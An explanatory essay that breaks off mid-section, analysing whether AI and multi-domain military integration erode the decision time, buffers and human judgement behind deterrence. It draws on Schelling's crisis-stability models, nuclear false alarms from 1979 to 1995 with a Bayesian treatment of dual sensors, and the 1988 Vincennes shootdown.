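# How AI and multi-domain military integration erode the time, buffers and human judgement behind deterrence

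## What deterrence needs time, buffers and judgement for

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the potential attacker that it will fail or do them more harm than good. It is the main purpose of most nuclear arsenals and of many ordinary armies, since a garrison near a border can discourage an invasion. Strategists have studied since the 1950s when deterrence holds and when it breaks down. That depends partly on weapons, and partly on how long leaders have between a warning and a response, what buffers stand between them and an irreversible step, and whether anyone is in a position to question what the instruments show.

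Armed forces now use artificial intelligence to sort sensor data, pick out targets and recommend actions. They are also linking sensors, weapons and headquarters on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace so that any sensor can send data to any weapon. This is known as multi-domain integration. Some strategists argue that the two developments together remove the time, buffers and human judgement on which deterrence has relied. Judging that argument requires knowing what deterrence needs them for.

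### Punishment, denial and the second strike

Deterrence by punishment threatens damage the attacker would not accept, such as the loss of its cities. Deterrence by denial threatens to stop the attack from reaching its goal. Gerson (2009), in *Conventional Deterrence in the Second Nuclear Age*, sees a practical advantage in denial because forces built for it can still fight and win the war if deterrence fails, whereas a state that relies on punishment can only keep hurting its enemy until it gives up.

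Nuclear deterrence rests mostly on the threat of punishment, because nobody has a reliable defence against a large nuclear attack. An attacker who could destroy the other side's missiles and bombers on the ground would have little retaliation to fear, so deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who did much to build this theory, explained the point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980) using the revolver of the Old West. The revolver let either man in a gunfight kill the other but did not ensure that both would die, so it rewarded whoever drew first. If both men could count on living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain by drawing first. Strategists use the term crisis stability for a situation in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking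 first.

Schelling drew the odd conclusion from this that bigger arsenals on both sides can make a first strike harder. Suppose that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one missile on the other side, and that the defender needs 100 survivors to retaliate. The attacker must then fire just over 200 missiles against 200, more than 800 against 400, and more than 2,400 against 800. Schelling also thought that each side should welcome the other's undetectable submarines, and that the US Navy should search hard for a way to find submarines while hoping that there was none.

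### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Weapons that favour whoever shoots first are dangerous even when nobody wants a war. Schelling's paper *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) opens with a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But each may shoot in self-defence because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

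A small model shows when this fear becomes a reason to act. Let peace cost nothing. Striking first costs L1, because some retaliation gets through. Being struck first costs L2, which is larger. A leader who expects an attack with probability p loses p × L2 on average by waiting, and L1 by striking. Striking first looks better when

p × L2 > L1, or in other words p > L1/L2.

If L1 = 60 and L2 = 100, the leader strikes only if an attack seems more than 60 per cent likely. (The numbers are illustrative, and only their ratio matters.) Suppose better sensors and more accurate missiles let the first striker destroy most of the enemy's force, so that L1 falls to 20 and the threshold to 20 per cent. A leader who thinks an attack is 30 per cent likely would have waited before but now strikes, even though neither side has become more aggressive.

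Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, called this threshold the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). He applied his formula, which reduces to L1/L2 if peace counts as zero, to a proposal to strengthen deterrence by stationing unprotected, slow-reacting missiles in Europe. The missiles could have weakened deterrence instead. A Soviet surprise attack could have destroyed them, so they would hardly have raised Soviet losses from striking first, but they would have added a good deal to Soviet losses if America struck first. If L1 stays at 60 and L2 rises from 100 to 150, the threshold falls from 60 to 40 per cent. The missiles would also have made an American first strike more rewarding, giving Moscow a reason to raise its estimate of p.

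The model treats p as given, but each side's p depends on what it thinks the other side fears. Schelling tried to derive a step-by-step build-up of suspicion from this and at first could not. If both players know the basic chance that the other will attack irrationally or by mistake, mutual fear adds nothing until one of those chances crosses a threshold, and then both attack. In his example the threshold was 50 per cent, so fear added nothing when the chance was 20 per cent on each side, but both players attacked when it was 80 per cent on one side and 20 per cent on the other.

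The gradual spiral came back when he added warning systems that make mistakes. A leader who grows more afraid of surprise will accept weaker evidence of an attack, and so is more likely to "retaliate" after a false alarm. This gives the other side more to fear, so it accepts weaker evidence too, which makes the first leader more afraid still. Both sides are rational in this version, and the danger comes from how little evidence each will act on.

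### What leaders do with time

Decision time is the time a leader has to decide after detection, assessment and reporting, before a response would come too late. It determines which p the leader acts on, although it does not appear in the inequality. Suppose an alarm puts p at 30 per cent and L1 is 20. A leader who must choose immediately will strike. If the leader has ten more minutes, an officer can check a second radar. The officer finds nothing, p falls to 5 per cent, and the leader waits.

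Checking is the most obvious use of time, but leaders also need time to signal, and their opponents need time to notice the signal and work out what it means. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling (1966) discussed bombers that take off in a crisis as a show of resolve, and suspected that such displays impress an enemy only if they involve some sacrifice or risk. Leaders also need time to consult, since governments do not have a finished plan for every crisis, and what they choose can depend on who happens to be in the room. Consulting allies takes longer still. According to one entry in Roberts's (2021) literature review, *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies, Multi-domain Complexity, and Strategic Stability*, faster warfare may leave no room for the compromises that alliances depend on. Bargaining and backing down take longest, because the two sides have to send offers and withdraw their forces.

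A buffer is anything that separates a warning or incident from an irreversible response, such as distance, physical preparation, layers of approval or a recognised limit between kinds of war. Most buffers give leaders more time, but physical preparation can leave them with less. Bombers in flight burn fuel and tire their crews, so if they turn back they are less ready than before they left. Similarly, crews could not keep some early missiles fuelled indefinitely. Schelling saw that leaders who have taken such a step come under pressure to use their forces before they become less ready.

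Schelling treated warning time and survivable forces as partial substitutes. A government whose missiles will survive an attack can wait to find out what caused an ambiguous alarm. If its enemy knows this, the enemy can relax a little too. When both sides are in that position, he wrote, both can safely follow the rule "When in doubt, wait."

### Ordinary armies and the quick victory

Conventional deterrence works without nuclear threats and relies on denial. The political scientist John Mearsheimer wrote the standard book on it in 1984. In *Conventional Deterrence*, an interview about that book, Mearsheimer (2018) defines it as persuading an adversary not to start a war because the expected costs and risks outweigh the benefits. Gerson quotes his best-known claim: "The threat of a war of attrition is the bedrock of conventional deterrence." States considering an attack usually want a short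 war with limited losses, and deterrence tends to fail when they expect to get one.

One of Mearsheimer's cases is Germany in 1939, when Hitler wanted to attack France soon after Poland fell but his generals held him back because they doubted they could win. Germany attacked the following May, by which time the generals had a plan for a rapid armoured breakthrough. Mearsheimer names Japan in 1941 and Egypt in 1973 as exceptions to the rule, states that went to war despite poor military prospects because their leaders found the political situation intolerable.

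Mobilisation matters to deterrence because it gives the defender warning. An army that has to call up reserves and move them to the frontier usually cannot hide it, so the defender has time to reinforce or negotiate. Gerson worries most about an attacker who skips this stage, seizes a limited piece of territory before American forces can arrive, and then digs in. The forces already in place then matter more than each side's total strength.

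So if AI helped an attacker find and destroy targets fast enough to promise a quick victory, Mearsheimer's theory would predict weaker deterrence. But when Mearsheimer was asked about autonomous weapons and AI in 2018, he said he did not see them making conventional deterrence more or less likely to work. He also thought strategic surprise had become harder since the 1980s, because states had become better at penetrating each other's communications. He said he did not know whether cyberattacks would reward haste. They would if a first attack paralysed the other army's command network, but not if the victim could still wreck the attacker's network in return.

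### The timetables of 1914

Mobilisation should give states time, and Europe before the First World War is the usual example of it taking time away. *Crisis Instability and Preemption* (2017), by the historian Francis Gavin, explains why. Germany planned to defeat France with most of its army before Russia could assemble its forces, then move troops east by rail. A Russian or French head start would ruin the plan. Once one state mobilised, its neighbours had to follow or risk defeat, and nobody could easily reverse or redirect hundreds of thousands of men on tightly scheduled trains.

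This left Russia few safe options. Full mobilisation would threaten Germany and might lead it to mobilise in return. Mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone would not threaten Germany, but Schelling explains that the Russians could not convert a partial mobilisation into a full one, so they would have been exposed to a German attack.

The leaders of 1914 had plenty of time by the standards of a missile crisis. Austria-Hungary's leaders debated for more than three weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand before they issued their ultimatum to Serbia. Less than two weeks after that, all five of Europe's great powers were at war. Ministers could meet, telegraph each other and change their minds. But even without computers, they were much less able to stop halfway, because staff officers had settled the sequence of mobilisation years earlier and few politicians understood the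 railway plans. The officers had made their judgements in advance, for a crisis they could only imagine.

Van Evera (1984) argues that Europe's leaders were wrong about the military facts, because machine guns, barbed wire and even the railways favoured the defender. In the model's terms, they acted on a mistaken value of L1. Historians have since challenged the account in which rigid timetables produced a war that nobody wanted, and Gavin reports little consensus on the war's causes. The timetables are good evidence that plans can narrow a leader's choices, but the evidence that they caused the war is much weaker.

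### The erosion argument

The current worry about AI takes these older ideas and adds claims about technology. Its supporters put it in different ways, but as a set of premises it runs roughly like this:

1. Deterrence holds in a crisis if leaders can afford to wait, either because they have time to check and negotiate or because their forces will survive an attack.
2. Distance, slow preparation, layers of approval, hidden forces and the line between conventional and nuclear war used to make waiting affordable.
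3. AI, connected to sensors and weapons in every domain, weakens these buffers.
4. States adopt it anyway, because each fears being slower than its rivals.
5. As the pace rises, people hand decisions to machines, or approve what the machines recommend without enough checking.
6. Leaders will therefore strike first, or lose control of events, in crises that they would once have waited out.

James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, makes most of this argument in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He covers exposed forces, delegation to machines and escalation at machine speed, but concedes that the debate is largely speculative because nobody has yet seen AI at work in a real nuclear crisis. Watson, in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality* (2026), focuses on the shrinking interval between detection and retaliation. Al-Rodhan, in *The Uncertain Future of Deterrence*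 (2026), argues that deterrence always assumed a known adversary and enough time to think, and that new technology undermines both assumptions. Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is mainly associated with the dangers of delegation and of machines that react to each other.

Several mechanisms are at work in these accounts, and any of them could be real without the rest.

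The most familiar change is a faster kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the damage. Software of the kind that American forces used against Iran in 2026 speeds up these steps. Watson imagines a crisis in the western Pacific in which a system detects unusual fleet movements and infers that missiles will soon be deployed. Within minutes, political leaders have a brief with confidence scores and recommended responses, but nobody is sure what the fleet is doing. Speed matters to deterrence if it rushes the people who decide on war or gives an attacker hope of winning quickly. Faster strikes in a war already under way need not do either.

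Delegating decisions to machines can weaken human judgement or replace it. In the mild form, a human still formally decides, but a decision-support system sorts the information and recommends actions. The risk is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In the strong form, the machine makes the decision to fire. Johnson fears that a system built to seize tactical advantages would treat an attempt to calm a crisis as the prelude to an attack. Michael Horowitz, Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green, in a passage that Roberts quotes, add that the states most willing to accept brittle automation will be those that doubt they could retaliate without it.

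Delegation could also strengthen deterrence, at least in theory. In the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* (2026), Ved Shinde retells a thought experiment by Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, in which autonomous American ships enforce the blockade during the Cuban missile crisis. If the Soviets had known that the ships would fire automatically, the choice between peace and war would have been theirs. But Moscow might have taken the warning for a bluff, and a malfunction could have started the shooting anyway.

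Sensors that expose hidden forces matter most for nuclear deterrence, because they would lower L1 directly. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, whom Roberts also quotes, argue that accurate missiles have already largely defeated hardened silos and that remote sensing is now making forces harder to hide. Others in the same review doubt that AI can find enough submarines and mobile launchers to make a disarming strike work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report similar doubts from the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures to defeat even a superintelligent attacker. They answer that an unfounded fear of a first strike could still make states quick to attack. The outbreak of war in 1914 makes that hard to dismiss, though an unfounded fear is easier to correct than a real vulnerability.

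Entanglement is the dependence of nuclear and conventional forces on the same sensors, communications, bases or weapons. James Acton, in the same review, argues that in a war between the United States and China or Russia, both sides would have strong reasons to attack communications that serve conventional operations, and could cripple nuclear command in doing so. The result could be inadvertent escalation, caused by an act that the attacker did not expect to be seen as escalatory. Ukrainian strikes on Russian warning radars are a more recent example of the problem. Entanglement does not require AI, but multi-domain integration can deepen it by putting more weapons on shared networks. Roberts also records the opposite claim, that more non-nuclear options make nuclear use less likely.

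A flash war is a hypothetical conflict in which opposing automated systems escalate faster than people can intervene. The name echoes the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped make American share prices plunge and rebound within about half an hour. A flash war could happen only if both governments let their systems fire without human approval and neither had a working way to stop them. Horowitz, in work that Roberts cites, is sceptical, arguing that countries go to war for political reasons and that accidental wars have mostly been a myth. Schelling remarked that a canoe can be safer than a rowboat if it makes the passengers more careful. Similarly, fear of automated escalation might keep governments out of crises, provided that they understood the danger beforehand.

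### Minutes were short before AI

The main objection to this argument is that missiles removed most of the decision time long ago. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to travel between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a nearby submarine can take much less. Detection, assessment and reporting use up part of that time. In 1966 Schelling described the "awful choice" created by a force that can react within fifteen minutes, which is whether to launch on an uncertain warning and perhaps start a war by mistake, or wait and perhaps lose the force. Horowitz argues that today any fast weapon able to threaten command systems strains stability, whether or not it is autonomous.

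Cold War strategists favoured survivability as the remedy. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), Schelling was already concerned with forces that would not have to be launched at the first alarm. Submarines and hardened silos could not slow an incoming missile, but they made it less dangerous to wait before responding.

Short timelines alone are therefore weak evidence that AI erodes deterrence. For nuclear forces, anyone making that argument has to show that AI shortens the few minutes that remained, transfers the judgement made in those minutes to a machine, or makes surviving forces vulnerable enough (or leaders afraid enough) that waiting becomes dangerous again. For conventional forces, where warning could run to days or weeks, they have to show that AI has led attackers to begin expecting quick victories.

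AI can also give leaders more time to decide. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, and detection, assessment and reporting take 18, leaving the leader 12. If software cuts those 18 minutes to 8, the leader has 22. Whether leaders keep the extra ten minutes or their commanders use them to shoot sooner depends more on orders and training than on the software.

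## Nuclear false alarms from 1979 to 1995

The time a leader has to respond to a missile attack depends on where the missile comes from and how quickly the warning system recognises it. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out the American schedule for responding to a Russian missile fired from land. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, was a persistent critic of launch on warning, the practice of launching nuclear missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the incoming missiles land.

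| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the heat of the missile's motor |
| 4 | Warning crews report how confident they are that the threat is real |
| 4–9 | Staff contact the president and whichever advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | A senior commander briefs the president on the attack and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
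| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–22 | The president gives an order, the Pentagon transmits it and crews authenticate it |
| 22–27 | American missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads land |

This gives the president about seven minutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) puts the figure at less than ten, and NTI, a Washington group that works on nuclear risks, puts it at two or three at best. Radar is the second check on the satellites, but may not detect anything until minute 15, when the president has two minutes left.

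The deadline at minute 17 applies to the missiles in silos. American submarines would not start firing until about minute 35, after the first warheads had landed, so a president who waited could still retaliate as long as orders could reach the submarines. The United States has kept the option of launching sooner because it complicates an attacker's plans. A Reagan-era directive told planners not to rely irrevocably on launch on warning but to leave Moscow unsure (National Security Archive, 2019). *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, also recommended keeping the option, but called for better protection of the forces and their communications so that a president would feel less pressure to use it.

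Submarine-launched missiles leave much less time. In 1997 American, British and French submarines patrolled about 3,200 kilometres from Moscow. *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997) estimated that Russia therefore had less than 15 minutes for its whole response, with a few minutes each to detect the attack, decide and send the order. The journalist David Shipler (2022) reports that if Russian satellites miss the launch and radar detects the missile first, just over 10 minutes remain before a missile from a submarine near Norway lands, and about 17 minutes before one from Wyoming does.

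### Two faults at NORAD

Shortly before nine in the morning on 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the American and Canadian headquarters that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software for testing NORAD's computers had somehow got into the live display, and NORAD could never reproduce the failure exactly. The usual explanation, by contrast, is that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake.

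Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that something was wrong. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. Senior officers held a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that would have brought in the president, and dismissed the alarm in less than six minutes. These details come from a memo by the defence secretary, Harold Brown, which William Odom prepared for President Carter in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes as the time NORAD took to make its own assessment. Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without the president on board.

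Accounts disagree about whether the nuclear forces went on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their aircraft, whereas Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown wanted to reassure the president, but he was writing within days of the event and had the military's records. Geoffrey Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, says that the missile launch centres received a preliminary warning, which could be true even if Brown was right.

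The alarm of 3 June 1980 was messier. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Pavel Podvig, 2023) pieces together the following timeline, in Eastern Daylight Time, from official accounts that differ in places.

- **02:25** A display at SAC shows two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later it shows 200. By one account SAC phones NORAD, which has no sign of a launch.
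- **02:27** SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines.
- **02:28** NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything. SAC's display clears, and the crews shut down their engines but stay on board.
- **02:31** SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles.
- **02:37** A Pentagon display shows 200 submarine missiles. Two minutes later the duty officer calls a conference, and soon the display shows 220 land-based missiles that have supposedly already landed.
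- **02:40** NORAD judges the information false.
- **02:49** The Pentagon officer nevertheless moves up to a threat assessment conference. Two minutes later the airborne command post of the Pacific forces takes off.
- **02:54** NORAD formally reports that there is no attack. The conference ends at 02:57 and SAC's alert a minute later.

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarm. NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD had no display of what its own equipment was sending.

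*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) found that staff at every command post had stopped believing the data within minutes, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit a plausible attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The alert still took 33 minutes to end, longer than a missile from Russia takes to arrive. Three days later, NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault. The false warnings came back, and SAC again sent its crews to start their engines.

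Robert Gates, a former White House aide, writes in his memoirs that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was woken by a call at 3 a.m. and told of 250 Soviet missiles, then of 2,200. A minute before he planned to call Carter, Brzezinski heard that other warning systems showed nothing. Historians have usually linked the call to the November 1979 false alarm, but Daryl Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits a 3 a.m. call much better, because the 1979 alarm came later in the morning.

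### Sunlight and a research rocket

Shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983, the new Soviet Oko warning satellites reported several missile launches from the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the control bunker. The satellites watched the edge of the Earth so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. This was meant to reduce false alarms from clouds and snow. Forden explains that the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields had lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the sensor.

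Petrov decided the alarm was false. He later said that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." He also distrusted the satellites. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he spent most of his working time adjusting Oko's software, and the Soviet Union had put the system into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready.

Ground radar would have detected real missiles some minutes after the satellites did, and Physics Today notes that it showed nothing unusual. But if Shipler's 17 minutes also held in 1983, a missile from Wyoming would have been in the air for about 13 minutes before any radar could detect it. Until then, an empty radar screen could not rule out an attack, and Petrov had only the satellite data and his own judgement of its reliability. Forden writes that Petrov refused to pass the alert on. More probably, his superiors already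 had it, because the computers sent such alarms up the chain automatically, and his contribution was to insist that it was wrong.

The alarm of 25 January 1995 began with a real rocket, which Norwegian and American scientists had launched from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. To Russian radar crews it looked like a Trident, an American submarine missile, and when its stages separated, it looked like several missiles. The crews had reason to take even one missile seriously, because a single warhead exploding high in the atmosphere could have blinded the radars before a larger attack. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the crews.

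Blair and colleagues report that senior officers took about eight minutes to determine that the rocket was heading out to sea, which left a few minutes before their deadline to respond. Forden adds that Russia's satellites still covered the American missile fields and would have shown no launches there.

It is uncertain whether the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said that he had used his nuclear briefcase, which connected him to his commanders, for the first time. In Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020), which collects the competing accounts, a former CIA official calls the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Podvig, in the same collection, doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day, thinks the briefcase scene may have been staged for him the next day, and rates the danger at three out of ten. Moscow never officially disclosed the details, as Podvig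 (2005) notes in *Reducing the risk of accidental launch*, so the eight-minute figure is best treated as an estimate.

### Why two kinds of sensor

American warning crews look for confirmation from two sensors that work on different physical principles, a rule they call dual phenomenology. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor, and radar detects a solid object in flight. Sunlight on a cloud can cause a false alarm from an infrared satellite but will not produce a radar track.

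Bayes' rule shows how much the second sensor adds. Let p be the chance of an attack on a given night before any alarm, d the chance that a sensor detects a real attack, and f the chance that it gives a false alarm on a night without one. After an alarm, the chance that the attack is real is

d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p)).

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 1 in 100,000, d is 99 per cent and f is 1 in 1,000. In 100 million such nights there would be 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would detect 990 of them. It would also give about 100,000 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real, even though the sensor is very good.

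If a second, equally good sensor makes errors independently of the first, both will detect about 980 of the attacks, but both will give a false alarm on the same night only about 100 times. When both alarms sound, the chance of a real attack is 980 in 1,080, or about 91 per cent.

If leaders in a crisis already put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100, one alarm from one sensor raises their estimate to 91 per cent. The sensor is no better than before, but their fear has already raised the estimate as much as an alarm from a second sensor would have in calmer times.

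| Evidence | Chance of a real attack, starting from 1 in 100,000 | Starting from 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor gives an alarm | 1% | 91% |
| One gives an alarm, a second is working and detects nothing | 0.01% | 9% |
| Both give alarms, errors independent | 91% | 99.99% |
| Both give alarms, errors partly shared | 9% | 99% |

In the last row, the second sensor also gives one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms, perhaps because both depend on the same computer. This cuts the predictive value of a double alarm in peacetime from 91 to 9 per cent. If the second sensor repeated every false alarm of the first, it would add no information.

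The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 were faults of this shared kind. They arose in the computers and communications behind the sensors, so NORAD's display could show an attack that the satellites and radars had not detected. Officers could recognise the alarms as false because the satellites and the radars that watched for submarine missiles also sent their data directly to SAC and the Pentagon. But the radars that watched for land-based missiles reported only to NORAD, so when a false warning showed 2,020 land-based missiles at 02:31, SAC had no radar data of its own to compare. Podvig points out that if an AI program had produced the warning, phoning NORAD might not have helped, because NORAD might not have known how the program reached its result.

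Once the officers had compared the data, their situation matched the second row of the table, with an alarm on one display and working sensors that detected nothing. In peacetime, that evidence implies about a 1 in 10,000 chance of a real attack, so they were right to be calm. In a crisis, the same evidence implies a 9 per cent chance. The leader in the earlier example, whose threshold for striking is 20 per cent, would still wait at 9 per cent but would strike at the 91 per cent implied by the first alarm alone. Whether the leader strikes could therefore depend on whether there is time to check the second sensor.

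### Judgement or procedure

People usually conclude from these incidents that human judgement prevented a nuclear war. Brown similarly warned Carter in 1980 that false alarms would happen again, but said "human safeguards" would contain them.

The American alarms were some way from a launch. Hart and Goldwater denied that the country had come close to nuclear war in June 1980, since sending crews to their bombers was reversible and an attack required many further approvals. Five years later GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions." The two accounts are compatible, because starting bomber engines is itself a premature reaction. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, thinks officers might have gone further if relations had been worse or if the alarm had coincided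 with a Soviet missile test. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see the American alert and raise their own, which is the spiral of false alarms that Schelling had described. An official could only say he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

Opinions differ more widely on the 1983 alarm. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, says it "could very easily" have led to nuclear retaliation. That depends on how Soviet leaders would have responded to a warning. Podvig says standard procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a semi-automatic system, to help it retaliate after such explosions. If he is right, the alarm from Petrov's bunker would have had to pass through several layers of command, and leaders would still have waited for explosions before launching. Blair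 believed that launch on warning became central to Soviet strategy as the sensors improved. The National Security Archive finds the evidence too thin for a definite answer, but reports that Soviet planners had at first ruled out a quick launch because their warning systems were not good enough. An alarm from one new satellite system therefore seems unlikely to have been enough to trigger a launch by itself.

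Procedures deserve some of the credit that people give to judgement, but they also did some harm. In 1979 officers could be sceptical within a minute because engineers had given SAC and the Pentagon direct lines to the sensors. In June 1980 the duty officer at SAC followed his instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Podvig can find no good reason for the later conferences, and suspects that the operators kept working through their checklists because no checklist covered a display they simply did not trust. SAC afterwards turned a sensible judgement into a rule by telling its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the sensors' own before acting.

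Petrov's judgement was sound, but his reasoning that a real attack would involve many more missiles would not have worked in every false alarm. Forden observes that the number of launches could not have reassured him if the sunlight had produced hundreds of them. The NORAD display of 1979 showed the kind of massive attack he had learned to expect. In 1995, Russian officers worried about a single rocket because they thought a war might begin with one.

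### What the survivors can show

The other side was not attacking in any of the four cases, so the alarms tested whether nuclear forces could hold their fire, and they did. That record does not show that the risk was small, because even if each serious alarm had carried a 20 per cent chance of a launch, there would have been about a 41 per cent chance of getting through all four without one (0.8 to the fourth power).

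A larger sample provides a little more evidence about the risk of a launch. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 that dealt with possible threats to North America. If each had carried even a 2 per cent risk of a launch, the chance of getting through them all without one would have been about 5 per cent. However, officers could dismiss most of these threats quickly, so the conferences provide little evidence about the rare alarm that looks convincing. The record also suffers from selection bias, because a full-scale nuclear war would have left few people to document the alarm that started it. RAND found that the United States does not appear to have a consistent method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

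Another reason for caution is that none of the four alarms came during an acute military confrontation, although relations were tense in 1983. In such a confrontation, a leader might put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100 even before a warning. False warnings did occur during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, some of them at NORAD, but they remained almost unknown for many years.

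## Air defence crews with seconds to decide: Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

Air defence crews may have less than a minute, in the middle of a battle, to decide whether an approaching object is an enemy. The officers who dismissed the nuclear false alarms had several minutes, and nobody was shooting at them. Armed forces keep people at the controls of air defence weapons partly so that someone can stop a mistaken shot, but an American warship in 1988 and American missile batteries in 2003 still destroyed aircraft that posed no threat.

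### Seven minutes over the Persian Gulf

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting a gun battle with small Iranian boats near the Strait of Hormuz. The ship carried Aegis, a system of radar, computers and displays that can track many aircraft at once. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus with about 290 people on board, took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The timeline below uses local time and comes from the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

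| Time | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude Aegis recorded (feet) | On board the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | Taking off | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy". Another checks the airline timetable, but the flight is 27 minutes late |
| 10:19 | 40 | 4,000 | The ship begins radio warnings |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,200 | An operator reports a code that Iranian F-14 fighters use |
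| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship tells its commander that it intends to fire at 20 miles. An officer calls out that this may be an airliner |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 | Captain Will Rogers holds fire |
| 10:23 | 16 | 11,200 | Soon afterwards, an operator starts reporting that the aircraft is descending |
| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 | Rogers has turned the firing key, and the first missile leaves |

Rogers first heard of a possible threat about 3 minutes 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He spent most of that time dealing with the boats and a jammed gun, and had less than a minute for the final decision. He believed an F-14 was diving towards his ship and gaining speed, but Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing from take-off until the missile hit it, and sending only a civilian identification code.

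The F-14 report probably arose because the identification equipment did not automatically follow the airliner after the operator selected it leaving Bandar Abbas. For almost 90 seconds, the equipment remained set to receive replies from around the airport, where a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the code. The main Aegis system never linked that code to the airliner, but most of the crew stopped doubting the report after hearing "F-14".

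The investigators never fully explained the reports of a descent. The petty officer who made them had a screen that showed the aircraft climbing. He may have read out the shrinking distance and called it altitude, and Navy medical specialists suggested that stress had led him to fit the data to the attack he expected. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the reports on without checking his own console, and the large screens that Rogers used could not show altitude. Several men later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. Aegis recorded that altitude only 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the aircraft was falling.

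The crew of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft, and some of them recognised it as an airliner. Their captain judged it harmless, but his decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship and he was not in a gun battle.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought Rogers might not have fired had he relied only on the Aegis data. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because a climbing aircraft could still have attacked and the ship's warnings had gone unanswered. All three found Rogers's decision reasonable, but they were judging fellow American officers, so their admissions of error are more persuasive than their excuses. Crowe is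 right that accurate data could not have proved the aircraft harmless, but a steady climb and a civilian code would have given Rogers a reason to take the call of "possible airliner" seriously.

Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles but waited until about 10, which gave his crew roughly another minute and a half. Nobody used that time to check the aircraft's altitude, and the information reaching Rogers got worse.

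The crew's mistaken reports soon reached Washington. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe at first told the public that the aircraft had been diving, outside its usual air corridor, at more than 500 miles an hour. The shootdown did not lead to a wider war between the United States and Iran, but American leaders relied for a time on a false account of the incident.

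### Patriot's automatic mode

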